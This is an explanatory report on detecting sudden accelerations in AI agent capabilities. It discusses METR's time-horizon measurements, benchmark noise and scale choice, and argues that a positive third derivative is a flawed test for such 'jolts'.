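# Detecting and forecasting sudden capability gains in AI agents

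## What is a capability jolt, and what must a warning system do?

A capability jolt is a sudden change in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or in how fast they improve. For years AI has improved along fairly regular trends, which companies use to decide when to test a model for dangerous skills and governments use to judge how long they can wait to pass a law. A jolt disrupts plans based on these trends, and the later people notice it, the longer they rely on safeguards designed for earlier systems.

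A capability jolt may be under way now. Four researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. In November 2026 they concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

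### What an AI agent is, and how its abilities change

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools, such as running code or browsing the web, to finish a task. A person states the goal in ordinary language, and the model plans, acts, looks at the result and tries again. Engineers call the software that connects the model to its tools and memory "scaffolding".

An agent's abilities can change at several stages. During pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs. Engineers can also change a finished model's abilities without more training, by giving it better tools or by letting it compute for longer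 on each task, so that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation at run time. This makes monitoring harder, because a model tested on release day may be noticeably more capable six months later, even if its developer has released nothing new.

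Most of the evidence about ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, an agent might try to repair 500 faults in real software. Automatic tests check each repair, and the score is the share that pass. The score measures success only on those tasks, with that scaffolding and that computing budget. Any broader conclusion is an inference that can be wrong. Some models have met the test questions in their training data, and laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system is in ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this shortfall the "evaluation gap". Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the scores no longer show which models are stronger. Researchers call this saturation.

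Two measures stay useful longer than a single benchmark. A capability index merges scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic computes its own version. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

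### Where the word comes from

In physics, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and jolt (more often called "jerk") is the rate at which acceleration changes. In the podcast episode *Jolting Technologies*, the independent researcher David Orban (2019) applied the word to technology. Orban's example was a rocket at full power. Its thrust stays the same, but it gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its acceleration keeps rising. Orban argued that some technologies improve in the same way.

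A year later, *NVIDIA Proves That AI Is Jolting* (Orban, 2020) applied the idea to AI. It admitted to "very few data points" but predicted that by around 2022 "AI power" would double about every month. If that means training compute, the prediction was much too fast, which shows how easy it is to extend an acceleration too far when it is inferred from a few points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, or a doubling roughly every five months.

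Orban has used "jolt" for at least three different events. In the paper *Jolting Technologies* (2025), Orban defined a jolt as a positive third derivative of capability over time, tested a detector on simulated data only, and called for "robust monitoring and forecasting tools capable of detecting and characterizing such jolts". On the project's website, in *About Jolting Technologies*, Orban describes jolts as "discontinuous jumps". In July 2025, on the project's blog, also called *Jolting Technologies*, Orban hailed a fall in the doubling time of METR's time horizon from seven months to four as confirmation of the hypothesis. But a single fall in doubling time is a change from one steady pace to another, and the paper's definition does not describe a steady pace.

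### Three shapes of sudden change

Suppose a capability index has risen by 4 points a quarter: 100, 104, 108, 112. The next score is 120, so the gain has doubled to 8 points. The table shows the old trend and three other ways the series might continue. The last column gives the number of quarters, counted from quarter 4, until the index reaches 160, which stands for an important ability such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help.

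| | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 6 | Quarter 7 | Quarter 8 | Quarters until 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 112 | 116 | 120 | 124 | 128 | 12 |
| One-off jump in level | 112 | 120 | 124 | 128 | 132 | 11 |
| Lasting increase in slope | 112 | 120 | 128 | 136 | 144 | 6 |
| Slope that keeps increasing | 112 | 120 | 133 | 152 | 178 | 4 |

In the bottom row, the quarterly gains are 8, 13, 19 and 26, so they grow by more each time. Only this row keeps the positive third derivative that Orban's definition requires.

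After the one-off jump, 160 arrives a single quarter early. The sensible response is to retest the model that jumped, check its safeguards, and go back to the old calendar. A big enough jump can matter by itself, though, and one of 48 points would have reached 160 at once. A lasting increase in slope halves the remaining time, so the calendar has to change, along with the staffing of test teams and any law that takes effect on a fixed date. If the slope keeps increasing, a new calendar is out of date almost immediately, and people need to have agreed beforehand what they will do when certain signs appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, recommends triggers of this kind, such as agents that complete multiweek software projects on their own and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research.

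The policy writer Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues for this reason that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. Whether a model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16 matters little if the trend, which seems to have steepened once already in 2024, continues. The table supports this, but one point isn't enough to estimate a slope. In quarter 5, all three changed series are at 120, and the old trend could also show 120 because of one lucky measurement.

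More scores help to tell the three series apart, but slowly, because scores are far from exact. The quarter 6 scores of 124, 128 and 133 would be enough only if they were exact. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. If chance alone often moves an index score by 3 or 4 points, a warning system can't confidently distinguish the jump from the steeper slope until quarter 7 or 8, when the gap between them has grown to 8 or 12 points.

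The shape also depends on the scale. Time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours form a steepening curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted in doublings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody knows which is right, because no existing measure has units that represent equal steps in ability. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to time horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, would exceed all progress up to Opus 4.5. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but they are much less reliable for showing how much better, which is what a claim of acceleration depends on. A warning therefore has to state its scale so that people can check it, for example by saying "the index is rising twice as fast as it did last year" instead of "AI is accelerating."

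### How to judge an alarm

Statisticians have worked on a general form of this problem for decades. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes an observer watching a noisy series whose behaviour changes at an unknown moment, called the change point. The observer has to detect the change. Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm, and a false alarm is one raised before any change has happened. A warning system for AI can also fail by missing a change altogether, or by reporting it correctly but too late to be useful. Lead time, the interval between the warning and the arrival of the ability it warns of, measures how useful the warning is.

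A simple alarm shows how these quantities trade off against each other. It extends the old trend of 4 points a quarter and sounds whenever a new score exceeds that trend by more than a set limit. The example assumes that measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 3 points of the true value. The next table gives the results for the series with the lasting increase in slope. For simplicity, the delays are calculated as if scores after the change had no measurement error.

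| Limit above the trend | Average time between false alarms | Detection delay | Lead time before 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.6 years | 1 quarter | 5 quarters |
| 6 points | 11 years | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
| 9 points | 185 years | 3 quarters | 3 quarters |

Each quarter spent waiting for more certainty leaves one quarter less to prepare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls a detector like the one at the top of this table "trigger-happy", and warns that a more cautious one, like that at the bottom, takes a long time to raise the alarm. Mathematics alone can't determine which is better, because that depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a late one. A false alarm every 1.6 years does little harm if it only prompts another round of tests, but if each alarm halts a training run, people would soon start to ignore them.

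The one-off jump leaves every later score just 4 points above the old trend, so an alarm set at 6 points misses it unless measurement error pushes a score over the threshold. A better detector, which adds up small excesses over several scores, would catch it in time. If the slope keeps increasing, the same 6-point alarm goes off quickly, in quarter 6, but the score reaches 160 by quarter 8, so the alarm gives only half a year of warning.

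Watching more series brings more false alarms. With the limit at twice the standard deviation, a single series gives a false alarm about once every 11 years. Someone who watches 20 independent benchmarks with the same rule will see at least one false alarm in more than a third of quarters.

Delay also depends on how often measurements arrive. In a worked example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a detector needs 60 samples to detect a shift in an average, which takes two months if samples come daily and one second if they come 60 times a second. An attempt to speed up detection causes a false alarm at sample 112, before the shift occurs. Each developer of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) releases only a handful a year, so a monitor of AI progress has very few samples. Pooling many benchmarks helps. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*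 (2025) detected a doubling in the pace of progress about three months after it began.

### Monitoring, forecasting and characterising

Monitoring detects a change only after it has begun, so even a perfect monitor has some delay. Forecasting estimates the probability of a change in advance, for example a 20% chance that the pace of capability gains doubles within a year. A forecast can give far more lead time than an alarm, but it is harder to grade because one outcome proves little either way. Grading a forecaster takes many predictions, and about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting has too few settled predictions for this check.

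Anyone who forecasts by extending a trend line assumes there will be no jolt. Sarma and colleagues therefore ask for monitoring that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends", and warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

Orban's phrase covers two tasks, detecting a jolt and characterising it, and so far only detection has received the attention it deserves. Characterising a jolt means finding out how large it is, which skills it affects, what caused it and whether it will last. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, shows how hard each of these can be to determine. It scored well above the trend on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which was obvious from the chart.

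The estimated size of the speed-up more than doubled when the assumed break in the trend moved by one model. Anthropic's estimates, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines, put the new pace at 1.86 times the old if the trend broke at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it broke at the next model, Opus 4.6.

To learn which skills have changed, one has to look at individual scores as well as the average. If one skill out of 50 goes from 10% to 90% success, the average rises by only 1.6 points, which is easily lost in noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same effect during training, where the overall error can fall smoothly while single abilities appear abruptly. Outside estimates for Mythos on Epoch's public index showed no break. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks,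 where the gain was greatest. This evidence is weak because the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's numbers.

Todd lists four possible causes: a fluke, an unusually large one-time increase in training compute, general agent skills that will keep compounding, and AI models that speed up Anthropic's own research. In the spring, Todd found the first two most plausible. Anthropic credited human research and withheld the details. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests checking in such cases whether compute broke its trend at the same time. If it did, the extra compute may explain the gain. The paper adds that faster progress could justify more safety measures whatever the cause, because it increases risks such as cyberattacks.

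Only later models could show whether the change would last. The first evidence suggested a one-off, because Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend. METR's November estimate instead suggests a lasting change, with progress about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone still fit a single step at Mythos. The evidence for a lasting change of slope depends on models that Anthropic had not released, and it came seven months after the jump.

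## Can a jolt be detected as a third derivative?

Orban's 2025 paper proposes a test for jolts that doesn't work. The test involves measuring capability over time, calculating its third derivative, and checking whether the result is positive. If a monitor could recognise a jolt from the shape of the curve in this way, it might not need seven months to confirm it. The reasons the test fails help explain why practical detectors use simpler methods.

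### Orban's definitions and detector

Let C(t) be capability at time t, for example the number of problems a system solves per day. Its first three derivatives, C', C'' and C''', are its speed, its acceleration and its jolt. Orban defines two adjusted versions of C''', so that people can compare one measure of capability with another:

J = C''' / C

J_N = (C''' × C) / (C' × C'')

J removes the units of capability but keeps those of time, so it is measured in per year cubed. J_N has no units. Orban treats a J that stays above zero as evidence of a jolt.

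To estimate these quantities, an analyst first smooths the scores, for example with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a simple curve to a short window that slides along the series. The analyst then fits one continuous curve to the result, such as a high-degree polynomial or a spline (a chain of cubic pieces), and differentiates it three times. A significance test checks whether C''' stays above zero by more than chance would explain, and J or J_N gives the size of the jolt. Orban suggests fixing the smoothing settings in advance, because repeatedly adjusting them can create the jolt that the test then finds.

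The estimated third derivative also depends on the type of curve fitted to the data. In a cubic spline, the third derivative is constant within each piece and can change only where two pieces join, so the analyst's choice of joints partly determines the result. High-degree polynomials tend to swing up or down at the ends of a series, and a warning system relies most on the latest data.

Roughly speaking, Orban's "hybrid" detector combines tests of how far a spike stands out (peak ratio analysis), whether it has the expected shape (pattern matching) and how long it lasts (duration metrics). Orban evaluated the detector by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many artificial series with random noise and counts how often the detector is right.

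| Noise | Share of real jolts detected | Share of other series that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

With these rates, many alarms would be false if jolts are rare. For example, if one series in 20 contains a real jolt, half of the alarms are false at low noise and more than three-quarters are false at high noise. Orban's table also gives no detection delays. A smoothing window normally uses scores from both sides of a date, so the procedure is better suited to describing a past jolt than to detecting a new one.

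Orban used simulated agent scores that followed exponential, S-shaped and jolting curves, because long, consistent records of real agents were hard to obtain. Orban's *Research & Code Repository* lists an "AgentBench Analysis" that applies the detector to "AI agent capabilities data". AgentBench is a real benchmark for agents, but the paper presents this case study as a simulation. The paper also includes a formula for how a jolt fades as a limiting resource runs out. The effective jolt is J × (R_max − R) / R_max, where J is the theoretical jolt, R is current use of the resource and R_max is the most that developers can sustain. When R is half of R_max, the effective jolt is half of J. Orban suggests estimating R from public records of computing use, but adds that precise values would require help from AI companies.

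Later work has not carried out the analysis that the 2025 paper planned. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026) cites that paper as an empirical "analysis of AI capability benchmarks" that points to a positive third derivative, but the 2025 paper contains only the plan. The 2026 paper proposes an experiment on a different subject, how grant review panels check AI-generated claims.

Orban came closest to using real data in the blog post on METR's doubling times, *Jolting Technologies Hypothesis Confirmed in Real-Time* (Orban, 2025). The post compared doubling times from different tests. METR's trend on its own software tasks was seven months, while the median for nine other benchmarks, on subjects from mathematics to self-driving, was four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17. METR called the second set of estimates rougher because it had not run those tests itself. METR also reported that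 new models such as OpenAI's o3 were above the seven-month trend on its own tasks, which is better evidence of a faster pace. Orban did not calculate a third derivative from any of these figures.

### Steady growth passes the test

Suppose AI improves exponentially at a constant rate k, so that C = e^(kt). Each differentiation multiplies by k, which gives C' = kC, C'' = k²C and C''' = k³C. The third derivative is always positive, even though the growth rate never changes. J equals k³, and J_N is exactly 1. J is about 1.7 per year cubed if C doubles every seven months, and about 9 if it doubles every four months.

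Exponential growth is the most familiar pattern in AI progress, and every exponential trend is a jolt under the rule that J must be above zero. But Orban recommends checking the detector on exponential series and counting any alarm as an error, which contradicts that rule.

"Superexponential" growth usually means growth whose doubling times shrink. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a stricter definition in a 2026 essay on the mathematics of intelligence explosions (rapid growth that could result if AI systems kept building better AI systems). He calls growth superexponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, which requires the relative growth rate to rise past every fixed level.

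A short calculation shows how this differs from a positive C'''. Let a = C'/C be the relative growth rate. The doubling time is then about 0.69/a, so it shrinks whenever a rises, that is, whenever a' is positive. Since C' = aC, the product rule gives:

C'' = (a' + a²)C

C''' = (a'' + 3aa' + a³)C

A positive third derivative of capability, C''', is not sufficient for shrinking doubling times. If a = C'/C is the growth rate, then C''' = C(a'' + 3aa' + a³). For a steady exponential, the doubling time is constant and a' and a'' are zero, but a³ keeps C''' positive. The a³ term can even outweigh a falling growth rate. If a is 1, a' is −0.2 and a'' is zero, the bracket comes to −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, so C''' is positive while doubling times get longer. The same happens throughout the curve C = t⁴. Its third derivative, 24t, keeps growing, but its doubling time rises from about 0.19 years in year 1 to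 1.9 years in year 10.

A positive third derivative isn't necessary either. Orban calls it "necessary but not sufficient" and treats shrinking doubling times as its direct consequence. But when a rise in the growth rate levels off, a'' is negative and can outweigh the other two terms, making C''' negative. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four over three months, the kind of change Orban hailed as confirmation, and the growth rate rises along a smooth S-shaped path (half a cosine wave). Doubling times shrink throughout, yet C''' is negative for about the last month.

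A benchmark on which models improve slowly from 90% to 95% could register as a jolt, even though progress is slowing. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve towards 100%. On the standard (logistic) S-curve, the third derivative turns positive again at 79%, because the slowdown starts to ease. Orban advises analysts to use only the period before saturation, which would remove this case but none of the others.

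J_N is more useful than J if one compares it with 1 instead of 0. In terms of the growth rate a, J_N equals 1 + (a'' + 2aa') / (a(a' + a²)), so it is above 1 when the growth rate climbs steadily.

| Growth curve | C''' | J_N | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| t⁴ | positive | 0.5 | lengthens |
| t × e^(kt) | positive | below 1 | lengthens |
| e^(kt) | positive | exactly 1 | constant |
| 2^(2^t) | positive | above 1 | shrinks |
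| S-curve above 79% | positive | negative | lengthens |

Every curve in the table passes the paper's test, but only 2^(2^t) has shrinking doubling times. Orban's paper mentions t × e^(kt) as another form of superexponential growth, although its growth rate, k + 1/t, falls over time. In an earlier essay, Orban used 2^(2^x) as the model of a jolting technology and pointed out that it curves upward even on a logarithmic chart, where an exponential is a straight line. That description is stricter than the formal definition and fits the idea of a jolt much better. Even so, a threshold of J_N = 1 would not fully fix the test, because the formula still contains a'', so J_N can drop below 1 while the growth rate is still rising, but more slowly.

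### The sign depends on the scale

A better formula would still need numbers for C, and the choice of scale can change the sign of the third derivative, even for the same models over the same period. Suppose a capability index rises by a steady 14 points a year, and every 7 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. The third derivative of the index is zero. The time horizon, measured in hours, doubles every six months, so its third derivative is positive. If the score on a single benchmark follows the standard S-curve as the index rises, its third derivative is negative while the score is between 21% and 79%.

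Ord gives a real example from chess. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same programs have improved exponentially on that measure, and Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

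If capability has no natural scale, any set of numbers that keeps the models in the same order is equally valid. Suppose someone replaces the scale C with a new scale D = g(C), where g is any smooth function that always rises. The derivatives become:

D' = g'C'

D'' = g''C'² + g'C''

D''' = g'''C'³ + 3g''C'C'' + g'C'''

Since g' is positive, an improvement on the old scale is still an improvement on the new one. But the second and third derivatives now also depend on how g curves. With a suitable g, an analyst can make any smooth rise look like acceleration, a slowdown or a straight line. Unless evidence from outside the scores favours one scale, the sign of C''' depends as much on the choice of scale as on AI progress.

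Ord shows that whether growth is superexponential also depends on the choice of measure, because a measure can grow superexponentially while its logarithm does not. Whether growth would reach infinity in a finite time depends less on this choice, since a measure reaches infinity exactly when its logarithm does. But what reaching infinity would mean still depends on the measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, which a model could achieve while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning. Ord suggests also tracking how long one round of AI-assisted AI development takes, which has the advantage of being measured in units everyone agrees on.

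The choice of scale matters much less when one compares progress only with the recent past, because a smooth change of scale can bend a line gradually but can't create a sharp corner. Suppose the slope of the index suddenly doubles, from 14 to 28 points a year. On another smooth scale, the slope is 14g' just before the change and 28g' just after it. Capability barely changes in between, so g' is the same in both, and the slope doubles on every such scale. In the time horizon example, the doubling time falls from six months to three.

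The scale itself could also produce an apparent acceleration if testers added a new kind of task at about the level frontier models had reached, and models improved faster on the new tasks than on the old ones. Researchers can check for this by looking for the same change in measures built from different tasks. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI examined four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one scale, although the three results are weaker evidence if the metrics share tasks or if testers changed them all at around the same time.

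The ratio of two slopes is independent of the scale only close to the corner. Over longer periods, capability changes more, so g' can change too, and the ratio again depends on the choice of scale. Comparing very short stretches on either side of a change would minimize this problem, but measurement error makes that impossible.

### Each derivative multiplies the noise

Measurement errors grow quickly with each derivative. Suppose a capability index has one score per quarter, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated slope between two neighbouring scores is their difference divided by 0.25 years. The difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the division multiplies this by four, to about 11 points a year. Each further derivative requires another score and another division by 0.25.

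| Quantity | Calculation from neighbouring scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | (x₂ − x₁) / 0.25 | 11 points per year |
| Second derivative | (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / 0.25² | 78 points per year squared |
| Third derivative | (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / 0.25³ | 572 points per year cubed |

Suppose the slope doubles from 14 to 28 points a year within a single year. The average acceleration is then 14 points per year squared, far below the standard error of 78. If the acceleration starts at zero and rises at a constant rate over the year, the third derivative is 28 points per year cubed, about one-twentieth of its standard error. For the third derivative to be two standard errors from zero, a common minimum for statistical significance, the error in each score would have to shrink from 2 points to about 0.05.

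Orban's procedure would do better than this because it fits a curve to many scores instead of using four, but not by enough to detect the jolt reliably. The best cubic fit to two years of quarterly scores, nine in all, estimates the third derivative with a standard error of about 20. If the jolt of 28 continued for those two years, the slope would rise fivefold, from 14 to 70 points a year, but the estimated jolt would typically be only 1.4 standard errors above zero.

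Comparing slopes would reveal the same change easily. A straight line through the five scores that span the second year would have a slope of about 46 points a year. The old slope, estimated from nine scores over the two years before the jolt began, is 14. The difference is 32, with a standard error of 2.7. The method also works for a sudden, lasting change in slope, which produces no sustained jolt. If the slope doubles overnight from 14 to 28, five scores from the following year would show a difference of about five standard errors.

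These figures are only a guide because real errors are not fully independent. Subtracting one score from another removes an error that raises all scores equally, but an error that affects only the newest models could look like a change of slope. Better data would still leave some uncertainty. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, since growth outside that period could make up for any shortfall within it.

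Practical detectors therefore compare slopes over longer windows instead of estimating a third derivative. This reduces noise, but it delays the alarm and makes the result more sensitive to the choice of scale. Shorter windows give less certain estimates. For example, in its original report on time horizons, METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this faster figure was quite speculative because it rested on only six data points. METR later added longer tasks to the test and removed flawed ones, and the new estimates confirmed the steeper slope.

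## Which measurements give a usable record of agent capability?

Comparing slopes over a year or more works only if scores mean the same thing at the start and end of the period. Most benchmarks saturate too soon for this. METR's time horizon avoids the problem by placing very short and very long tasks on one scale, and the ECI avoids it by linking many short-lived benchmarks. Both records are long enough to show a trend, but their estimates are least certain for the newest models, which a warning depends on.

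### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began by measuring how long tasks take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score automatically. The 66 shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person up to 30 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where no usable time exists, they use an estimate.

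METR then connects a model to tools and runs it six to eight times on each task. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

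The table applies this to two invented agents, each with eight attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Task length | Agent A: passes | Agent A: fitted curve | Agent B: passes | Agent B: fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 of 8 | 90% | 8 of 8 | over 99% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 8 | 68% | 8 of 8 | 99% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 8 | 32% | 7 of 8 | 91% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 8 | 10% | 5 of 8 | 61% |
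| **50% time horizon** | | 2 hours | | 22 hours |
| **80% time horizon** | | 32 minutes | | 8 hours |

Agent A's horizon is in the middle of the range of task lengths tested. One more successful 16-hour attempt would raise it from 2 hours to 2.5. Agent B's horizon is longer than the longest task, so the estimate depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. One more success at 16 hours would raise it from 22 hours to 39, and one fewer would lower it to about 15.5.

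The real calculation also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

### The pace is more certain than the level

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53.

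| | Original suite (2025) | Revised suite (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed by people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models. The estimated recent pace became about 20% faster, although both calculations used mostly the same models. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Anyone tracking capabilities who switched task suites without re-testing old models could easily mistake such a change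 for faster AI progress.

Some of the steepening may also come from using human time as the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. The scale could therefore explain part of the speed-up around 2024, but it doesn't explain growth beyond an hour.

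Errors in the human times affect the trend less. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such errors and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave harder tasks to faster people, it would underestimate the length of the hardest tasks. This possibility is untested and could affect the trend as well.

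Results from a separate benchmark show the same pattern. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's approach to a different set of tasks and found a doubling time of 4.8 months. But it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, while METR's estimate was 12. The length of an AI's time horizon is therefore much less certain than the finding that it doubles every few months, and detecting jolts requires only the doubling rate.

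### When the tasks ran out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined how much the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on choices in the analysis. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

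Using only the private tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded a few public machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of task.

The human times are noisy too. By METR's analysis, 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed lengths. Correcting for this might lower the time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

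METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the best-known record of agent progress, lost precision just as a sudden capability gain may have been occurring. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the pace since 2024. When METR added Mythos to the page, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The page later listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

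METR published an extended version of its task suite on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

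The update lets the record continue, but a trend that spans the old and new tasks needs the same check as the January revision. Human timing is also scarcest for long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and fourfold errors in the lengths of the other 26 would be large enough to hide two doublings or create the false appearance of them.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

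When Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to contractors who were new to it, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore suggests reading a "2-hour task" as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in 2 hours.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are artificial and its human sample is small and biased. METR's tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. These are strong reasons not to use METR's time horizons to make forecasts about jobs. They are weaker objections to using the horizons to detect a change in the pace of progress, since Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on their tidier and messier tasks.

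Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The difference between newcomers and experts could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would still leave a gap of roughly twofold to eightfold. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. This widening gap is a more serious problem for a warning system than a constant gap, which would leave the measured pace of progress unchanged.

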